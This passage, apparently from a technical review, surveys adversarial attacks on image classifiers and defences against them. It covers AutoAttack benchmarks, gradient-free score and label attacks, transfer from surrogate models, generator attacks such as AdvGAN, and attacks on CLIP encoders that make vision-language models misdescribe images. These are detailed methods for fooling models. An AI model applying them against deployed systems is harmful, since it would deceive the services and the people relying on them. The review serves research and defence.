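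Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle that narrow set but had no resistance to PGD.

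Training against PGD gave partial protection. A CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version was 56.1% accurate under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Some small networks failed to learn under this training and predicted the same class for every image.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation masked its gradients by making the logits very large. Other defences can use a non-differentiable operation that makes gradients hard to compute, which Wiyatno and colleagues call "shattered gradients", or a random operation that obscures them, which they call "stochastic gradients".

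If a defence rounds the pixels, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's output but replace it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. In their tests, a randomised defence by Yang and co-authors had 26.3% accuracy under attack, compared with the 52.8% originally reported.

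Gradient masking often makes a defence appear to do better against a strictly stronger attacker, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues call "hardness inversion" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). An attacker who can read the gradients can always ignore them, so if a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, its search must have got stuck. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, screens for this by comparing white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15 for the gap.

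### AutoAttack and the current records

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a test of a defence wouldn't depend on how well someone had tuned the attack. Its main component, APGD, starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, to explore the allowed set, then uses smaller steps to refine the best result. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

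Automatic step sizes help less than a good loss does. On the 43 models that Croce and Hein used to compare losses, switching from the best fixed-step version of PGD to APGD lowered average accuracy by only 0.84 percentage points with cross-entropy. Most of AutoAttack's strength comes from combining four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
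- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also for nine classes
- Square Attack, which uses the model's scores and no gradients

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and co-authors, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted DLR version reduced it to zero. On another, by Xiao and co-authors, FAB did not fool the model on any image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. On all but one of 49 models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points on 13 of them.

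These results fit Mądry and colleagues' conjecture for their own networks but not more widely. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model only from 47.04% to 44.04%. But for defences that mask their gradients, resisting PGD was weak evidence that they would resist other attacks.

AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, since new models might resist AutoAttack without being robust in general. The table gives the records listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The last column is the average gap in ordinary accuracy between defended models and undefended ones with the same or a similar architecture.

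| Dataset and limit | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model, unaltered images | Average accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.52 |

The newest model in Bunzel's July 2026 count dates from 2024, so no model broke these records in 2025 or the first half of 2026. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the best CIFAR-10 model under the same $L_\infty$ limit reached 59.53%.

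Much of the progress since then has come from scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% by training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. They predict that accuracy will level off near 90% regardless of training compute. Even matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations with current methods, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

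### Warping, recolouring and perceptual distance

Norms compare the original and changed images pixel by pixel, so they overstate some changes that people hardly notice. If a sharp edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel, the values along it change by their full range, about 32 times a budget of 8/255.

Warping attacks use this gap. Instead of adding to pixel values, the attacker moves them:

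$$x'(u,v) = x\big(u + a(u,v),\; v + b(u,v)\big)$$

The functions $a$ and $b$ give the offset at each position, and the attack interpolates between pixels when an offset isn't a whole number. This interpolation makes the image differentiable with respect to the offsets, so gradient search works as before. The constraint limits the size of the offsets and penalises neighbouring pixels that move in different directions, because uneven movement makes straight lines wavy.

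In a recolouring attack, one function $c$ maps every colour to a new one, so that $x'_i = c(x_i)$ for each pixel $i$. For example, all pixels of the same red change to the same new red. The constraint limits how far any colour can move and requires similar colours to map to similar colours. The overall change may be large in every norm but look like different lighting.

Perceptual distances try to measure visibility more directly. Guo and colleagues list several in their survey. The simplest, peak signal-to-noise ratio, is just the $L_2$ distance on a logarithmic scale, so it has the same weaknesses. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the two images inside a neural network:

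$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat\phi_l(x)_{hw} - \hat\phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the normalised output of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of which images look more alike.

No simple formula brings an image back within an LPIPS limit, so attackers usually add the distance to the objective as a penalty. LPIPS is also a neural network, so a strong enough search may find images that have a small LPIPS distance from the original but look different to a person, a problem that norms don't have.

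### Do small norms measure anything that matters?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on small norms has little to do with security. Besides noting that small norms match human perception poorly, they point out that real attackers rarely need to hide their changes. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers also want the stream to avoid detection. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

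Gilmer's team also tested a norm defence against a less restricted attacker, using Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was then the best defence within its norm limit. When they changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six tries to find an error. People could still read the digit in both cases.

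The best reply is that a small norm limit sets a minimum requirement. If the limit is small enough that no person would change their answer, a model that fails within it will also fail against any attacker with more freedom. A computer can also check the limit exactly, without people judging each image. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that Goodfellow, one of their co-authors, and his colleagues first intended the norm problem as an easily scored toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones, but they say it hasn't. RobustBench partly disagrees, citing work in which norm robustness helped with unseen kinds of change.

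I think the minimum-requirement argument is sound for models that fail the test, but passing is little evidence that a model resists other attacks. The argument also depends on the allowed change being small enough, and 8/255 may already be too large for CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the AI model GPT-4 examine the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. The team judged 727 invalid because too few of these reviewers could still recognise the original class. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small, but the problem may grow as defences improve, because earlier work cited by the team found that attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

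Norm defences also increase errors on unaltered images. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of them, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. This attack works about 13 times as often against the defended model. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks within the budget.

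## Attacking image classifiers without their gradients

PGD needs the victim model's gradient at every step, and deployed classifiers rarely provide it. An attacker who can only submit images can either use the classifier's outputs to work out which changes help, or compute the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the victim.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the victim returns class probabilities, an attacker can estimate a derivative by nudging one pixel value up and down and comparing the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used the formula

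$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at the $i$-th value and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001. Their loss is Carlini and Wagner's margin, computed from the logarithms of the probabilities. Since $\log p_i-\log p_j = z_i-z_j$, this recovers the logit margin exactly, unless a probability has rounded to zero.

A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates only 128 values at a time. It also starts with a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation, which it enlarges to fit the image, and later concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

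Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once, in random directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(t\mid x+\sigma u_i)-P(t\mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is an image of random noise, $\sigma$ sets the size of the nudge, and $t$ is the target class. The bracket divided by $2\sigma$ is roughly the slope in direction $u_i$. Weighting each direction by its slope and averaging gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. A rough estimate is enough because PGD uses only the sign of each entry.

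With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this attack made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of ImageNet images, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number ZOO needs to estimate one full gradient. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. In this setting the output would normally omit the target class, so the attack starts from an image of that class and gradually moves it towards the original image.

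A defender can interfere with these estimates. Brendel and colleagues point out that randomness inside the model makes small score differences unreliable, and that some robust training methods leave the scores almost flat around each image.

### Random search with squares

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a loop with very few parts. The $L_\infty$ version begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe shifted by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position, chooses $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ for each colour channel, and applies that shift to the whole square:

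$$x^{t+1} = \begin{cases} x^{\text{new}} & \text{if the victim's margin for the correct class falls} \\ x^t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The squares start at 5% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 × 224 image, they are 50 pixels wide at first and 3 pixels wide near the end of a 10,000-query run.

Square Attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 convolutional network on every test image at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, taking 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half the images. These attacks were untargeted, so the counts aren't comparable with the 11,550 above.

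The shape of the update strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with independent signs, instead of in a square, the average rose from 73 queries to 401. They argue that squares work better because a convolutional filter responds to a small window of neighbouring pixels, and a square contains more complete windows than any other shape of the same area. For example, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10.

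Square Attack can also beat white-box attacks on models that mask their gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against $L_\infty$ changes, and gradient attacks under an $L_2$ limit work badly on it. With an $L_2$ limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### Walking along the decision boundary

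A victim that returns only a label gives the attacker no sign of progress until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues got around this with Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already gets wrong. For an untargeted attack this can be random noise, and for a targeted one it is any picture from the target class. The attack then tries to get closer to the original image without losing the wrong label:

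1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens its steps if far fewer than half do and lengthens them if about half or more do.

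On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those of white-box attacks, but it needed about 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Boundary Attack produces an almost invisible change much earlier and uses most of its queries to shrink that change further. Defensive distillation barely affected it on MNIST, where the median squared change rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10, the median slightly more than doubled but remained tiny.

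Each rejected step in Boundary Attack costs a query and contributes nothing to the direction of the next one. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejections as well. Let $\phi(x')$ be 1 if $x'$ fools the victim and −1 if it doesn't. At an image $x_t$ on the boundary, they estimate the direction of the gradient as

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

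where the $u_b$ are random directions of length 1 and $\delta$ is small. Directions that keep the wrong label pull the estimate towards them, and directions that lose it push the estimate away. HopSkipJump steps in the estimated direction, halving the step until the result fools the victim. A binary search along the line back to the original image then finds the boundary again. The first round uses 100 random directions and later rounds use more.

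The table shows the median Euclidean distance from the original after a given number of queries, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

A distance of 0.84, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about half a level on the 0–255 scale, and a distance of 36.86 changes it by about 24 levels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright use white-box figures for targeted attacks, which are harder, when they say that the untargeted attack matches white-box methods after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. Their targeted attack didn't match the white-box figures within 25,000 queries.

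*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by skipping most of the binary search. It compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the original image. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better, and the attack doesn't have to locate either boundary exactly.

Another approach is to build a score from labels. Ilyas's team added random noise to an image many times and used the resulting labels to measure how robustly the classifier assigned the image to the target class. They could then reuse their gradient estimation method with this score. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images but needed a median of 2.7 million queries. One commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the label-only attack would cost about $6,500 per image, compared with about $22 for the attack that uses every class probability.

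Services can also limit the rate of queries or flag long series of nearly identical images. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, and at that rate a full run of Boundary Attack would take about 11 hours.

### Transfer from a surrogate

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target model, because the attacker does all the optimisation on a surrogate model. It can work because models trained on similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries near an image. These boundaries match only partly, and optimising thoroughly against the surrogate can make the adversarial image less effective against other models.

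Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used the gradients of a surrogate model, Inception v3, to create adversarial images, then tested them on a victim model, Inception v4. One step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%. Repeating the gradient step many times fooled the surrogate on 100% of images but the victim on only 22.8%. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting in training, because the search settles on a peak in the loss that exists only in the surrogate.

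**Momentum** was their remedy. The attack adds up the gradients from all steps so far, scaled to equal size, with a factor $\mu$ that controls how quickly old ones fade:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Momentum adds up each pixel's gradients over many steps, so gradients that keep changing sign cancel while those that keep the same sign build up. With momentum, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% on the surrogate model and rose to 48.8% on Inception v4.

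*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) applies **random transformations** to the input. At each step, with probability $p$, the attack resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. This in effect maximises the average loss over many versions of the image, so the attack gains little from a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters. Transforming every input makes the adversarial examples transfer much better but succeed less often on the surrogate itself, because the attack never computes a gradient on the untransformed image.

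*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, and that resizing causes most of the reduction.

**Ensembles** use several surrogates together. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. Dong and colleagues combined $K$ models by averaging their logits,

$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, z_k(x),$$

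with weights $w_k$ that add up to one. This transferred better than averaging the models' probabilities or their losses.

### A benchmark with equal settings

New transfer attacks appear often, and their papers use different models and baselines. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) reviews more than 100 such attacks and compares them under common settings. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-type images, ResNet-50 as the default surrogate, 10 steps for untargeted attacks, and a limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel value, which is four times the limit in RobustBench's ImageNet test.

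The 13 victim models were four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four vision transformers and five defences. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them through attention, so its architecture is very different from ResNet-50's. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the untargeted attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Vision transformer (ViT) | Average over all 13 |
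|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 99.6 | 7.5 | 27.7 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| With random resizing and padding | 98.7 | 27.5 | 49.6 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 46.3 | 67.9 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 68.4 | 77.5 |
| DRA | 94.3 | 75.3 | 86.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

GRA averages gradients from points near the current image and damps changes that flip sign between steps. MEF, the best of the gradient-based methods, looks for regions where the loss stays high all around the altered image, because a slightly different model is more likely to have a high loss there too. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data, without changing the search. OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. For the same number of steps, methods that compute many gradients per step take more computation.

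The averages include the surrogate model, which raises the scores of weak attacks most. Without it, iterated gradient sign drops from 27.7% to 21.7%, and GRA only from 67.9% to 65.4%. The measure also counts every wrong answer as a success, even if the model misclassified the image before the attack. On an adversarially trained model, iterated gradient sign scored 39.7%, momentum 40.6% and GRA 49.7%. Such similar scores from different attacks suggest that the model already got many of these images wrong.

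Some newer methods did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, averaged 52.7%. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, and AI-FGTM also scored below plain momentum. Among the transformation attacks, LPM and MaskBlock averaged 39.7% and 41.8%, below the 49.6% for the original resizing method. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, such as testing a new transformation attack only against gradient-based ones. Using the same settings for every method may put some at a disadvantage, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 10 points.

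Averaging an ensemble of four convolutional surrogates raised the mean success rate on the four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. Of the four methods with adaptive weights or controlled gradients that Wang and colleagues cite, only AdaEA beat this simple average, by 67.1% to 66.8%. Their results therefore hardly support their conclusion that such methods do better.

The benchmark also covers trained generators, which replace the step-by-step search with a network.

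### Choosing the wrong label

Transfer becomes much harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Different models may all misclassify an altered image but give it different labels. Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones, yet targeted success was still sharply lower for every method they tested in both settings.

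| Attack | Average, untargeted | Average, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 76.4 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 41.5 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 37.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| DeCoWA | 74.4 | 23.8 | 59.8 | 7.2 |
| BSR | 74.0 | 23.6 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| STM | 73.0 | 17.6 | 56.7 | 3.4 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 4.3 | 52.7 | 1.0 |

BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, made ResNet-50 itself output the chosen label on all the images, but ViT on only 4.4%. L2T, which learns a new combination of transformations at each step, did best, averaging 56.6%. Wang and colleagues write that Everywhere, an attack designed for targeted use, did best, but it averaged 41.3%.

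Most targeted attacks also failed almost completely against four of the five defences. L2T scored between 0% and 2.9% on those four. OPS was the exception, scoring between 36% and 49%.

### Shared encoders and vision-language models

Many newer systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders, turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. To classify an image, a program compares the image's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. Developers also use CLIP's image encoder to process the input images for vision-language models, which describe images in words.

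An attacker with a copy of the image encoder can work without access to the language model. They apply a feature loss to the encoder's output and search for a small change to the picture that moves its vector as far as possible. To get a particular wrong description, they can instead move the vector towards the vector of a chosen caption. A language model that receives the shifted vector may then describe something that isn't in the picture. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robustness in Both Domains* that because CLIP is easy to plug into other systems, attackers can optimise on CLIP and transfer the result.

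If the victim model uses the same encoder unchanged, the attack is white-box up to the language model's input. This is much easier than transferring an attack from ResNet-50 to a transformer with separately trained parameters. If the developer has fine-tuned the encoder or chosen another one, the attacker has to rely on ordinary transfer.

Little evidence shows how often this produces wrong descriptions. In their image tests, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran white-box attacks on the encoders with a budget of 2/255, so they didn't measure transfer to a separate vision-language model. Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers. In their review of other tasks, they say that attacks on models combining images and text often transfer poorly because the attacks don't sufficiently account for how the two interact. The success rates in their benchmark therefore can't be used as estimates for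 vision-language models.

A defence called FARE uses the same feature loss in reverse. It fine-tunes the image encoder so that its vector for an attacked picture stays close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered picture. Because vectors for ordinary pictures change little, a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the language model.

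## Generator networks: GANs and diffusion models

The image attacks described so far start from scratch for each image. An attacker who wants to alter thousands of images can instead train a neural network, called a generator, to make the changes. Once trained, the generator alters each image in a single pass, usually without the victim model.

### Adversarial transformation networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a generator $g_\theta$ for each target class $t$ by minimising

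$$\sum_x \Big[\beta\,\|g_\theta(x)-x\|_2 + \|f(g_\theta(x)) - r(f(x),t)\|_2\Big].$$

The first term keeps the output close to the original image. The second pulls the victim's output probabilities towards a list $r$. To make this list, the attack copies the victim's probabilities for the original image, sets the target class's probability to 1.5 times the largest, and rescales them all to add up to one. For example, if the probabilities are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the third class is the target, the list becomes about (0.37, 0.07, 0.56). The other classes keep their order, which helps avoid unnecessary changes to the image. During training, gradients flow back through the victim to the generator, but the victim's parameters stay fixed.

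The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between success and likeness. On MNIST, lowering it from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one generator's average success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits became harder to recognise.

The generators also overfitted to the classifier they were trained to attack. One set of generators succeeded on 82.5% of images against that classifier but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The success rate was only 15.7% against one that had the same architecture and differed only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate from 15.7% to 34.7% on one unseen classifier and from 28.9% to 64.1% on another.

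### AdvGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added the victim model as a third network and called the result AdvGAN. Its generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, which the attack adds to the image. Training uses three losses:

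$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x+G(x),\,t)$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The fooling loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the victim $f$ moves towards the target class $t$. In the experiments, $\ell_f$ was Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. The realism loss $L_{\text{GAN}}$ depends on the discriminator's estimate $D$ of the probability that an image is unaltered. The hinge loss is zero until the perturbation's Euclidean size exceeds $c$, then grows with the excess. The full objective is a weighted sum,

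$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}},$$

which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises. Training repeats three steps:

1. The generator produces a perturbation for each image in a batch.
2. The discriminator sees the original and altered images and learns to separate them better.
3. The altered images pass through the victim and the discriminator, and the gradient of $L$ flows back to update the generator alone.

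Xiao and colleagues tested the losses on MNIST, limiting every pixel change to 0.3. With the fooling loss and a plain penalty on perturbation size, the attack succeeded on 86.2% of images. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised this to 91.1%, probably because a plain penalty keeps shrinking perturbations that are already small enough. Adding the discriminator raised success to 98.3%. This second gain is harder to explain, since the generator must then also make its images look realistic. Part of it may come from tuning, because only the full objective, as written, has adjustable weights.

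The trained generator altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. These times exclude the generator's training, so the method saves time only when an attacker has many images to use against the same victim model.

### Training against a black box

AdvGAN needs the victim model's gradients during training. When these are unavailable, Xiao and colleagues first train a surrogate to imitate the victim's output probabilities. This is called distillation, but the attacker trains the copy, unlike in defensive distillation.

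In static distillation, the attacker trains the surrogate once, on ordinary images, and then trains the generator against it. The surrogate may imitate the victim poorly on altered images, even if it does so well on ordinary ones. In dynamic distillation, the attacker therefore updates the surrogate after each generator update, by sending the latest altered images to the victim and training the surrogate on the victim's outputs.

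| Victim | Success with static distillation (%) | Success with dynamic distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3 | 81.8 |

Static distillation worked best against model C, which had the same architecture as the surrogate. The generator learns only from the surrogate's gradients, so the black-box attack still depends on transfer from the surrogate to the victim, although Xiao and colleagues say it doesn't. The attacker keeps correcting the surrogate, which requires the victim's probabilities and new queries in every round.

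### How well AdvGAN's claims hold up

Xiao and colleagues describe AdvGAN as having a high success rate under state-of-the-art defences. Against adversarially trained models, it succeeded on only 5.6% to 29.5% of images, though this was better than FGSM and an optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. The test measured transfer, because it assumed the attacker didn't know about the defence. The generator learned to fool an undefended model, and its images were then tested on a defended version.

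On CIFAR-10, all three attacks had their highest success rates against models trained on iterated attacks. Training on iterated attacks is normally the strongest of the three defences tested, but it causes more errors on unaltered images, so the success rates may include mistakes that the attacks didn't cause.

AdvGAN came first in a public contest to attack Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network "with 92.76% accuracy". That figure is the network's accuracy on the attacked images, so AdvGAN fooled it on at most 7.24% of them. When the generator could learn from the network's gradients, accuracy fell to 88.93%. Mądry and colleagues had already reduced it to 89.3% using PGD with 20 restarts.

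In a human study, 50 online workers saw pairs of ImageNet-type photographs for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the AdvGAN version 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. People would struggle to see almost any change that small, and the study didn't include images from other attacks, so it doesn't show that the discriminator is why the images looked realistic.

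*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial et al., 2019) gives the generator the victim model's internal features for each image, plus random noise, instead of the image itself. Its attack success rate on undefended models was slightly higher than AdvGAN's, for example 97.2% against 94.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. On defended models it was 20% to 43%, against 13% to 29% for AdvGAN. The paper's comparison table swaps AdvGAN's results for two of the defences, but AdvGAN++ still has the higher rate in every row when they are switched back. The AdvGAN++ training loss penalises large changes without capping them, so larger perturbations may account for some of the gain. The attacker also needs part of the victim model to compute the features for each new image, so AdvGAN++ loses one of AdvGAN's main advantages, which is that it doesn't need the victim after training.

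### One perturbation for many images

One of Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet generators learned to add nearly the same pattern to every picture, a faint piece of a soccer ball in one corner. A perturbation that fools a model on most images is called universal. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had already shown how to compute one without a generator. They looked for a single pattern $v$ that satisfies

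$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of training images. Whenever $v$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the result to fit within the limit. It keeps passing through the set until $v$ changes enough labels.

Each of six ImageNet networks had its own pattern, computed from 10,000 training images and limited to 10 levels out of 255 per pixel. The patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the pattern for GoogLeNet still changed more than 30% of the labels. These rates include images the network had already misclassified, so they aren't quite error rates.

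The patterns also transferred between networks, changing 39% to 74% of labels. On GoogLeNet, they caused images from most classes to be given one of a few dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think occupy large regions of image space. Retraining one network on images with universal perturbations gave little protection. A new pattern computed for the retrained network changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before.

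A generator can replace this algorithm. It turns random noise into a pattern, and training adjusts it until the pattern fools the victim model on many images. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) used one framework for universal and image-specific perturbations and reported the first effective universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) trained generators to make universal patterns that also work on other networks.

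*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends universal attacks to models that combine images and text. It pairs an image perturbation with a single word inserted into different sentences. Readers can notice the word, and transfer is still limited when the perturbation budget is small.

### Searching a generator's latent space

A generator can also serve as the constraint. An ordinary GAN turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image that resembles its training data. Changing $z$ slightly might thicken a stroke or narrow a building, whereas a pixel attack would add grain.

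Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN's generator $G$ together with an inverter $I$, which estimates the latent vector of a given image. They then looked for the nearest latent vector whose image gets a different label:

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\, \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The search samples vectors near $I(x)$ and widens its range until some of them change the predicted label. It needs only the victim model's predicted label, so it works even on models without gradients, such as random forests.

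However, the classifier's new answer may well have been right for some of these pictures. To turn "church" into "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case changed a tree into a tower.

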